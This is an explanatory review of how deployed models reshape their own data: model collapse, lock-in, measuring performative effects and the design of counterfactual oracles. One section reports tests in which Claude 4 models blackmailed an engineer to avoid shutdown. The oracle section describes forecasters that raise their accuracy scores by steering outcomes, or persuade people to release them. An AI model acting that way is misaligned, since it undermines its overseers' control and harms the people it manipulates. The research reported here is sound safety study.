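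"Delve" appeared in about 44 per cent more science and technology podcast episodes than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Twenty-eight of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most became more common. Use of "delve" then fell to 15 per cent below the expected level, after the press and social media had publicised it as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's later models also used it less. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common.

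An experiment with 496 people supports the idea that chatbots caused the change. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment took a single session, so it doesn't show how long people keep using a word they pick up this way.

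"Delve" comes closest of these examples to completing the loop, because it spread from models into papers and speech. But later models used it less, so the loop did not simply reinforce itself.

### Questions people stop asking in public

People who can ask a chatbot have less reason to post questions on public sites. This affects later models because developers train them on text from such sites. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, was an important source for early language models. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites a study that found activity there fell by 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The drop was largest for the most widely used programming languages.

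In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI program to sort 54,600 questions by difficulty and see which kinds disappeared. The share of basic questions fell from an average of 33 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 6.7 per cent three years after it, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. The total number of questions also fell, so the number of basic questions must have dropped by more than four fifths.

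Han and colleagues conclude that easy questions declined almost entirely in subjects that already had many posts. That would make sense, because models do best where they have had the most text to learn from, but the evidence for this contrast is weaker than the conclusion suggests. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions fell by 0.13 percentage points for common subjects and 0.11 for rare ones. Only the change for common subjects was statistically significant, but the two changes were nearly the same size.

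Chatbots may not explain the whole decline. On a sister site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). But the most highly rated users had begun to withdraw earlier, with their share of accepted answers falling from 53.5 per cent in 2020 to 10.9 per cent in 2022.

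*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by about 5 per cent relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent. Tests with AI-text detectors suggest that machine-written posts did not mask a decline in human-written ones.

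Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the same comparison for 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect. They found differences as large as those that other studies had attributed to ChatGPT. For example, communities for idle curiosity shrank by 18 per cent after its release, but they had already been shrinking at that rate. Han and colleagues, however, found no similar shift in Stack Overflow's topics when they checked an earlier period, 2019 to 2022. Chatbots therefore probably did replace many easy programming questions, but that result does not apply to every kind of advice.

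### Sites that close, and pages written for chatbots

Collecting text can also change what there is to collect, because website owners react to it. Many sites have a file called robots.txt, which tells automated collectors which pages they may copy. Shayne Longpre and others audited 14,000 web domains for *Consent in Crisis* (2024) and found that new restrictions in a single year had closed off about 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used training collection. The figure was at least 28 per cent among its most important, actively maintained sources.

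At first, the restrictions change only which text developers can collect, because they don't delete any of it. A crawler that obeys them collects less from well-maintained sites, so the rest of the web makes up a larger share of its data. Some site owners sell access instead. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024, and OpenAI made an agreement with Stack Overflow the same year. One developer can therefore have access to public conversations that another does not.

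Other website owners rewrite their pages so that chatbots will quote them. Pranjal Aggarwal and others found in *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024) that adding quotations, statistics and references could make a page up to 40 per cent more visible in the answers of AI search engines. If a crawler later collects such a page for training, the next model learns from text that the page's owner changed to suit an earlier model.

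### What happens when models train on models

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when models train on text or images from earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and others published the best-known demonstration in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text written by the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

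An example shows how rare things disappear. Suppose one text in 100 contains a certain phrase, and each model learns from 100 texts and reproduces their frequencies exactly.

1. The first 100 texts all lack the phrase with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.
2. A model trained on such a sample never uses the phrase.
3. The next model learns only from that model's output, so the phrase cannot return.
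4. If the sample does contain the phrase, its frequency still shifts at random in each generation, and it may disappear later.

In the long run, either every text contains the phrase or none does. The probability that it survives equals its original share, 1 per cent.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes two other errors that can add to this sampling error. The model may be too simple to represent the real distribution, or training may fail to find the best version of the model. Larger samples alone do not remove these errors, and each generation can pass them on to the next.

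### Does keeping the old data prevent collapse?

Matthias Gerstgrasser and others objected in 2024 that such experiments discard the old data in each generation, while on the real web new text is added to the old. Pooling old and new text reduces the effect of each new round, as in the earlier forecasting example.

Suppose that each model has to learn only one average, such as the typical length of a sentence, from batches of n texts. Measure length in units that give single texts a variance of 1. The first model's estimate then has an error variance of 1/n. If each model learns only from its predecessor's output, every generation adds another 1/n, so after t generations the variance is t/n. If developers keep everything, batch t makes up only 1/t of the pool and adds just 1/(nt²). The total is

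(1/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first model's variance. Gerstgrasser and others proved a limit with the same factor for linear regression. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the variance) for batches of 100 texts. In the last column, developers discard the old data but include 10 per cent new human text in each later batch.

| Generation | Replace all data | Keep all data | 10% new human text |
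|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Keeping all the data works best here, but by generation 100 developers must train on 100 times as much text. Making each batch larger can also help, even without any human text. If each batch is twice as large as the last and developers discard all earlier ones, the variance still never exceeds twice its first value.

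Researchers now mostly disagree about which conditions matter in practice. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) lists the quality of the first model, the share of real data and the growth of the training set as conditions. It also cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that keeping old data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that a small share of synthetic data did serious damage in some experiments. In others, it notes, developers could limit or avoid the damage, or benefit from synthetic data.

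The simple calculation can be too optimistic for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), errors built up even with 10 per cent fresh data, and the model's output spread farther and farther from the original distribution. However, a paper from November 2026, cited in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), gives a condition under which a simple Gaussian model avoids collapse even as the real data vanish.

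Experiments can also differ in what one generation passes to the next. *SIGMA* (2026) compares two procedures for language models. In one, every generation starts from the same original model and only the training text changes. In the other, each generation also starts from the previous generation's parameters, so errors can build up in the model as well as in the text.

Developers who collect text from the web do not choose how much of it is synthetic, and they may not know. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the studies that established model collapse do not provide a test for text of unknown origin. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer an independent reference point, because people now pick up words from language models.

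The calculation in the table can include this effect. If new human texts have moved halfway from the original average towards the latest model's average, the typical error settles at 0.32 instead of 0.23. If they moved all the way, they would be no better than the model's own text, and the error would grow as in the first column. But nobody has measured how far human writing as a whole has moved, and a few dozen fashionable words are weak evidence of a large shift.

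### Can stories about bad AI make AI bad?

The web also contains a lot of writing about AI, including novels and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or resist being shut down. A model trained on this material might learn that AI systems behave this way and then do the same. The stories would then be self-fulfilling, like the false rumour of insolvency that ruins a bank in Robert Merton's example.

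Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The models' training text differed in its content about AI. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what the system's developers or users wanted, for example by deceiving them. Some scenarios covered the same subjects as documents the researchers had added to the training text, and others did not. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

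| Training text | Matching questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories and articles about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories and articles about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones. Adding documents about misaligned AI made no difference on the other questions. After further training to turn the models into assistants, the model trained with those documents chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. The best evidence that existing writing does harm is therefore the improvement after Tice and colleagues removed it. The questions were also simple, and the models were far less capable than the leading ones.

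In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on as many about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason through mathematics and programming problems. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on either kind of document did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI failures of any kind may help a model learn to avoid them.

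Anthropic had more success with different documents. In tests with fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which left the model to rely on what its original training text had taught it about how AI behaves. They think the most likely source was science fiction. They trained a model on stories about AI that behaves well and on documents about Claude's constitution, a statement of the values Anthropic wants it to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and improvements of this kind lasted through later training. The result shows that such training can improve behaviour, but it does not prove that science fiction caused the blackmail.

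In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later training can undo such lessons. They invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. One model read 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about dispatchers who follow a charter even when another choice would be more profitable. It then trained on 8,192 examples in which the most profitable choice also followed the charter. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

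The researchers then replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2 per cent, with cases that favoured profit over the charter. A model trained on this mixture followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, although it still endorsed the charter in conversation. Writing about AI can set a model's default behaviour, but a small amount of direct training can override it. Whether the web's stories about AI affect a finished product depends heavily on how its developers train it afterwards.

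### Users and models that confirm each other

A loop between users and models could also strengthen shared beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines "lock-in" as a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and hard to change. In its mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate the same number. Each person makes noisy measurements and tells the AI the result. The AI combines these reports and announces an estimate, which people treat as independent evidence even though it is partly based on their own earlier reports.

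Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. One full trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by

g = (N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, g is 0.25. Old evidence returns with a quarter of its weight after one trip and a sixteenth after two, so it soon fades. With both weights at 0.2, g is 4, and the first measurements count four times as much after one trip and 16 times as much after two. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, which is too slow to offset this growth. Qiu and colleagues prove that if g is above 1, the group's estimate has no chance of converging to the truth.

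With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross this threshold. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so it would be a mistake to apply the formula to millions of users with the same weights. Fact-checking and new evidence that does not come from users can also work against lock-in.

They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model. Each copy played a person with an opinion taken from a Reddit debate and repeatedly consulted another copy, which was presented as an expert and drew its views from the other copies' opinions. On all four topics, the opinions were varied at first but converged near one end of the scale. The simulation covered the whole loop between opinions and advice, but it didn't involve people or train a new model.

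Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas in users' own messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If newer models learn from users and pass the same ideas back to them, variety should start to fall faster when a new version replaces an old one. By their main measure, this happened at all three version changes they could study.

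The results on individual users were weaker. Across six measures of variety, all the estimates for the most active users pointed to a loss after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole period, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and they do not know whether OpenAI trained the new versions on these conversations. If a new version is better at programming or homework, users may also bring it a narrower range of subjects without having changed their views.

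## How can a model's effect on its own data be measured?

Researchers who study chatbots from outside have to estimate how people would have written without them. The company that runs a model has better records, because it can log every case, prediction and outcome. But even with complete logs, the company may not be able to tell how much the predictions changed the outcomes, because a model normally gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features.

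Suppose that a bank measures each applicant's debt, x, and predicts the loss on the loan, p. It charges more interest when p is higher, which makes repayment harder. The actual loss is

y = ax + cp,

where a is the effect of the debt itself and c is the effect of the prediction. If the model always announces p = 2x, and the logs show losses of 2x, two explanations fit equally well:

- a = 1 and c = 0.5. Half of every loss comes from the prediction, since x + 0.5 × 2x = 2x.
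- a = 2 and c = 0. The prediction has no effect.

Recording more loans would not help, because p is exactly twice x in all of them. The forecasts are perfectly accurate under both explanations, so their accuracy can't show which one is correct either. But the difference will matter as soon as the bank changes its model. With a new forecast of p = x, losses will fall to 1.5x if c is 0.5 and stay at 2x if c is 0.

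The bank can find out which is true by adding a small random number r to each prediction. With p = 2x + r, the loss becomes 2x + cr. Applicants with equal debts now get different predictions, so the bank can calculate c from the difference in their losses.

### What it takes to recover the effect

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that the bank's problem is general. The proof assumes that predictions can change people's outcomes but not their features. If the deployed model always gives the same prediction for the same features, developers cannot identify the effect of its predictions from the data alone, however many cases they have. They also need either some randomness in the predictions or some knowledge of how features and predictions affect outcomes.

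Randomness requires the fewest assumptions, but it only shows the effects of predictions that the randomised model might have made. If the bank varies its predictions by up to 5 per cent, it learns about new models whose predictions differ from the old one's by up to 5 per cent. It would have to guess the effects of a very different model.

Developers can sometimes measure this effect without randomness if the model is more complicated than the relationship it predicts. Suppose the bank's model predicts p = 2x + x², and the bank knows that the direct effect of debt is linear. Losses are then (a + 2c)x + cx². The x² term can come only from the predictions, so its coefficient gives c. However, if the direct effect of debt is also curved, the bank will mistake part of it for its own influence.

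When a model sorts people into categories, developers can also measure a label's effect by comparing people on either side of a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff for "high risk" have nearly identical scores but get different labels. If all other influences change smoothly around the cutoff, a jump in outcomes there measures the label's effect. To apply the result to people far from the cutoff, developers must also assume that the label affects them in the same way.

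All these methods require a record of the model's predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use this record to train a second model that predicts outcomes from people's features and the first model's predictions. They tested this method on US census data with simulated reactions, and it worked when any one of the three conditions held. When none held, forecasts for a newly deployed model were worse with the predictions included than without them.

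Ignoring the effect also makes forecasts less accurate. If the response is linear, as in the bank example, deploying a new model raises the average squared error of a forecast fitted to the old data by c² times the average squared difference between the new and old predictions. With c = 0.5 and predictions that differ by 0.2, the increase is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01.

Without reliable assumptions about people's responses, then, developers can learn how much a model influences people only by influencing them further, which is another case of the dual effect. A gentler experiment also has to involve more people. Suppose losses among applicants with equal debts typically vary by 0.4, and the bank raises or lowers each prediction by 0.05 at random. With 10,000 loans, its estimate of c will have a typical error of

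0.4/(0.05 × √10,000) = 0.08.

If the bank changes predictions by only 0.01, it needs 250,000 loans for the same precision.

Institutions have reasons to avoid such experiments. If a lender randomized its predictions, borrowers would get random interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation currently prevents this. Some systems already add noise to their outputs to protect privacy, and developers could use that noise to measure the predictions' effect.

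### Holdouts, staggered release and users who affect one another

The simplest experiment uses a holdout, a randomly chosen group that is not exposed to the model's outputs. The difference in outcomes between the holdout and everyone else measures the effect of having this model instead of none. To measure the effect of a different model, developers must give different models to different random groups, or vary individual predictions as the bank did.

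In a staggered release, every group eventually gets the model, but in a random order. Developers compare groups that already have it with groups that are still waiting. The comparison ends when the last group gets the model, so it misses effects that take longer to appear. The results can also be misleading if the order isn't random, for instance if a company starts in the cities where it expects the best results.

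Both designs can fail when users affect one another. Suppose 1,000 drivers normally take the main road home, which takes 30 minutes. A company gives half of them an app that sends them all down the country road. With 500 cars on each road, both trips take 22 minutes. The holdout comparison shows no difference between drivers with and without the app, although the app has saved every driver 8 minutes. If the company then gives the app to all 1,000 drivers and it still sends everyone down the country road, the trip might take 32 minutes. That is 2 minutes longer than with no app, and the trial results would not reveal this problem.

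Researchers can reduce the problem by randomising whole towns or schools, so that most people who affect each other are in the same group. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) describes such a trial from 2014. The US Department of Education gave about half of 73 schools an early warning system that flags students at risk of dropping out. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no measurable difference in suspensions or low grades. The trial covered about 38,000 students but randomised only 73 schools, which makes small effects hard to detect. A national job market or a search engine may have no separate groups to randomise.

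### How far can a search engine move clicks?

Sensitivity, the number ε in the theory of retraining, limits how far the data move for each unit of change in a model's parameters. Someone overseeing a company may care more about the total change the company could cause. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, measure this with

P = max over actions f of the average over users u of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)].

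Here z(u) is a user's data under the company's current conduct, and z_f(u) is what those data would be if the company took action f. Performative power is the largest average change in users' data that the company could cause through its available actions. Unlike the test for clean separation, it includes changes that cancel out in the overall distribution, such as when two similar drivers swap roads.

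Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that, under certain regularity conditions, the most a firm can gain by steering is proportional to its performative power. A firm with no such power can only learn about the world as it is. Performative power also depends on competition. In a simple market model, a monopoly has the most, while two firms with interchangeable services have none.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured one form of this power without access to any company's algorithm. A European antitrust case prompted the study. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion because Google's search engine demoted rival price-comparison services and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

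The researchers wrote a browser extension that could change search pages before people saw them. For each search, it randomly left the page alone, swapped two results, or hid advertisements or shopping boxes. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks during their everyday searches, and the researchers could use 45,625 of them. Almost 99 per cent were on Google. The table shows how many clicks the usual first result lost.

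| Change to the page | Google searches | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Move to second place | All | 44% |
| Move to third place | All | 63% |
| Add a shopping box | With a shopping box | 23% |
| Add advertisements and a box | With a shopping box | 44% |
| Add both and move to second place | With a shopping box | 66% |

In the simplest test, moving the first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43 to 24 per cent. The larger losses in the last row apply only to searches where Google normally displays a shopping box, which made up 3.2 per cent of the data.

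Whichever result came first got the most clicks. A search engine that judged its ranking by clicks would therefore find any of the tested orders confirmed, so each order was close to a stable model. The experiment also separates the effect of a result's position from the effect of its relevance. Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than other results did there, so Google's ranking contains information about what people want.

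Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then estimate how much traffic Google could redirect from a price-comparison site. Suppose 80 per cent of the site's visitors come from Google, and 70 per cent of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. If demotion and added boxes reduce those clicks by 53 per cent, Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 per cent, of the site's traffic.

These figures are lower bounds on performative power, since the researchers tested only a few mild changes. They had contacted the volunteers personally, so the sample may not be typical, but the Commission had found a similar effect in Britain for a two-place demotion. The analysis also assumes that changing one search page does not affect how people search later, which might not hold for larger changes. An experiment on Bing during the Commission's investigation ended after a week because it made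 the results noticeably worse.

Harm can't be inferred from power over clicks alone. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, point out that sellers can respond to a new ranking rule by changing their prices or leaving the market. Accounting for these responses can reverse the conclusion about whether the rule makes people better or worse off. This extension, like the one that reordered feeds on X, changed too few people's screens to provoke such responses.

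### Did warnings change who graduated in Wisconsin?

Wisconsin's public schools provide a rare test of a prediction system that people used in practice. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 features, such as test scores and family income, to estimate each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time. It labelled the student's risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high.

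The risk labels predicted on-time graduation well. Among about 215,000 students, Perdomo and colleagues found that nearly 97 per cent of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those labelled moderate-risk and under 70 per cent of those labelled high-risk. But this accuracy doesn't show that the warnings helped, because if a warning leads to help that enables a student to graduate on time, the prediction will look wrong.

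Perdomo and colleagues measured the effect with a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just on either side of a cutoff between labels. The system took a threshold of 0.785 and allowed a margin of error of about 0.03 on either side, so students with scores below roughly 0.755 were labeled high risk and those above roughly 0.815 were labeled low risk. A student at 0.754 is almost the same as one at 0.756, but only the first has the high-risk label. If the label leads to useful help, graduation rates should jump just below the cutoff.

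| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation rate | 95% confidence interval | Students near the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

Both estimates suggest the warnings helped, but neither rules out zero effect. An increase of 4.8 points would be large, about equal to the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Even with ten years of data from a whole state, few students were close enough to a cutoff to be useful. Halving the width of the intervals would take about four times as many students near a cutoff.

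The scores also understated students' chances of graduating, as they might if the warnings helped students graduate. Among white students with a score of about 0.35, for example, around 80 per cent graduated on time. But the estimated effect of a label is far smaller than this gap, so the warnings probably don't explain most of it. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would not have shown how much of the error came from the system's influence.

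The study cannot show why the effect was so uncertain. The state did not tell schools exactly what to do about a high-risk score, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. Some schools may have ignored the labels, while others may have offered help that didn't work. The estimates also apply only to students near the cutoffs. If counsellors had limited time, they could have given more attention to students labelled high risk and less to those just above the cutoff. Comparing the two groups would then overstate the benefit to the school as a whole.

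### Telling self-caused drift from other drift

Developers often use drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when incoming data or a model's errors change. An alarm doesn't show whether the model caused the change. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes varying the predictions on a fixed timetable and checking whether the data change on the same timetable.

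A bank could divide applicants into bands by income. For 1,000 applications, it approves everyone in some bands and rejects everyone in the others, whatever its model predicts. Then it swaps the two groups and repeats. If approvals attract more applicants of the same kind, applications from each band will increase while the bank is approving them and stop increasing when it isn't. A recession or a new competitor is unlikely to follow the same timetable. The method compares how the number of applications changes under approval and rejection, and uses a statistical test to check whether the difference could be due to chance.

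Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. When predictions reduced the number of similar cases, it detected a moderate effect in 50 per cent of runs, an effect ten times as strong in every run, and an effect ten times weaker in only 4 per cent. The false alarm rate was up to 20 per cent in some experiments, although the researchers had set the test's threshold at 1 per cent. Sudden outside changes caused few false alarms, but they hid real effects if they came more often than the bank's swaps.

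A standard detector that monitors the data was better at detecting some changes the model caused, but it could not identify their cause. Another, which raises an alarm when errors rise, missed them all because the feedback in these simulations often made the model more accurate.

The checkerboard method also works poorly once a model has settled, because the data stop changing and leave no drift to detect, even if the model still shapes them. Developers therefore need to run the test early or disturb a stable system on purpose. Either way, some people get predictions that the developers know may be wrong, such as a refusal for a reliable borrower. The method also failed on a credit card dataset in which only 0.172 per cent of cases were fraudulent. No real dataset with known self-caused drift was available, so the researchers added simulated reactions to real records.

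### More influence, weaker guarantees

Experiments can show how people respond to a model, but the response also makes it harder to learn about the population from a sample. Rodemann and colleagues proved a limit on how much larger a model's error can be in the original population than in the sample that trained it. One part of the limit shrinks as the sample grows, while the other grows with m/n, the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to predictions. A larger sample does not reduce this second part if the same share of people respond.

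When a job centre uses predictions to choose people for training, training more people may do more good, but it leaves the centre with fewer records of how unemployed people fare without training. Randomising who gets training would let the centre measure the effect of the training, but it would still have no record of what the people it trained would have done otherwise.

For the strongest guarantee, Rodemann and colleagues recommend keeping the model trained on the original data and using later samples to estimate how many people respond. This explains their earlier result about retraining. Retraining on data from repeated deployments weakens the guarantee for the model itself, but those data can still improve the guarantee by giving a better estimate of the response. The estimate assumes that the sample represents the population. Developers might test a route app only in San Francisco,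 where drivers follow its predictions and make them come true, while drivers elsewhere in the Bay Area do the opposite.

They illustrated the limit with German employment records. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (about 3 per cent) had a change in at least one feature within 14 days. With 95 per cent confidence, the model's error in the population would exceed its error in the sample by no more than 0.30 on the logistic loss, a standard measure for probability forecasts. Of this, 0.01 came from the limited sample and 0.29 from the people whose data had changed. For comparison, giving everyone a 50 per cent chance produces a loss of about 0.69.

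In a second test with 41,585 people, the researchers simulated a policy of training between 1 and 50 per cent of them, assuming that everyone trained found a job. The worst-case limit on the error rose as the policy reached more people, but the actual errors could be much smaller.

The German records contain over 60 million rows, but Rodemann and colleagues call their study an illustration because a real application would need a record of past predictions, which is usually unavailable. Without that record, nobody can tell how many of the 1,816 changes resulted from predictions.

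## Can a predictor be built with no stake in the effects of its answers?

Measuring a model's influence on people usually influences them further, so some researchers have tried to design predictors that gain nothing from their influence. They start from the oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. A very capable oracle could help with science or policy, and it might be safer than a system that pursues goals in the world. But Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a perfectly sealed oracle affects the world through its answers, and that a clever enough one might find an answer that leads people to release it.

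The builders also have to train the oracle, and the obvious way is to reward accuracy. A proper scoring rule gives the best score to an honest report when the forecast cannot affect its target. If the forecast can affect its target, a system can also raise its score by making the event easier to predict.

### Why rewarding accuracy does not secure honesty

The quadratic score is a standard proper scoring rule. For a yes-or-no event it equals 1 minus twice the average squared error from the earlier coin example, where overstating the odds beat the only correct forecast by making the coin less random. An oracle can gain in the same way. Suppose that when it announces p, the event's probability becomes

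q = 0.6 + 0.2(p − 0.6).

The only forecast that matches the event's probability once announced is 0.6, which scores 0.52. If the oracle announces 0.61 instead, the true probability rises to 0.602. The error lowers the score by about 0.0001, but the event is now slightly less random, which raises the score by about 0.0008. A small exaggeration raises the score overall because the penalty grows with the square of the error, while the gain from moving the probability grows in proportion to the move. The highest-scoring report is about 0.633, although the event then has a probability of only 0.607.

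Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem. A rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best policy when forecasts have no influence. For any such rule and any forecast between 0 and 1, there is a response function with a slope below 1 under which that forecast is the only one that comes true, yet another forecast scores better. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad, smooth family, the probability is zero that a forecast between 0 and 1 both comes true and has the best score.

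They also proved a limit on the error. If moving the forecast by one unit moves the event's probability by at most L, then under the quadratic score, the best-scoring report for a yes-or-no question misses the true probability by at most L/2. With L = 0.5, the limit is 25 percentage points, and the error can come close to it. For example, if the only correct forecast is 51 per cent, the best-scoring report is 100 per cent, and the event then happens 75.5 per cent of the time.

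Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen linear responses. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared differences between two sets of probabilities. Over 948 runs, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities and 0.15 away from the correct forecast. The simulation shows that substantial errors arise easily, but because the responses were invented, it can't show how often real forecasts would have them.

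The earlier bank-run example, in which forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent all come true, shows what an accuracy score leaves out.

| Forecast of a run | Probability once announced | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

Among the forecasts that come true, calm and panic score the same, but an oracle free to announce anything would score highest by announcing that a run is certain. The best forecast at the calm end is about a 3 per cent chance of a run, which scores only 0.844. A system that maximised this score would therefore cause a panic, even if its only goal were accuracy.

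For yes-or-no questions, designers can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like, if they know a limit on the slope of the response. But any such rule must reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. The rule would still favour either the highest or the lowest of several fixed points. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

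This matters only if ordinary training can lead a system to exploit its influence. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways it could. A model might search through possible forecasts and compare their expected scores. Developers might select among versions of a model by their results, as in the experiments on auto-induced shift. A model trained only on historical data might also learn to maximise accuracy in general, and continue to do so when its forecasts affect the outcome.

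### Three different aims

Designers who want a safer oracle could aim for any of the following:

- **No influence.** The answer leaves the thing it is about unchanged.
- **No incentive to influence.** The system never scores better, in training or in use, because of what its answers bring about.
- **No choice among self-fulfilling answers.** If several answers would come true, the system does not decide which one people hear.

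Plain retraining does not directly reward a predictor for influencing people, but its forecasts still affect them, and the starting point can determine which fixed point it reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest such procedures because the procedures do not favour one fixed point over another. They show that prediction markets also end up close to a fixed point if each trader has little effect on the price.

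### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main design is the counterfactual oracle. It works in four steps:

1. The oracle produces an answer, which nobody sees yet.
2. A random draw determines, with a small probability, that nobody will ever see it. This event is an erasure.
3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the real outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
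4. Without an erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer.

Let F be the quantity in question, o the answer and S the scoring rule. The reward is

I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Only erasures count, so the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The answer cannot affect F in that case, which makes honesty the best policy again. The argument does not require the oracle to be weak or friendly. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that it is arbitrarily intelligent and that some answer would persuade people to release it. Such an answer would earn nothing, because people read answers only when the reward is already zero.

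They tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If a company would earn 6 without a forecast, a public forecast of p changed its profit to

0.7 × 6 + 0.6p.

The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly in cases where its forecast was erased. But when it forecast a profit of 6 and people read the forecast, the company earned 7.8. A public forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

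The guarantee holds only if the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic judge and the operators do not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. If they did, the first oracle's best answer would describe a world in which people read the second one's. Questions also need outcomes that a machine can check. If doctors ask whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when nobody has read the answer. Because the oracle learns only from erasures, a one per cent erasure rate gives it about one training example for every hundred questions.

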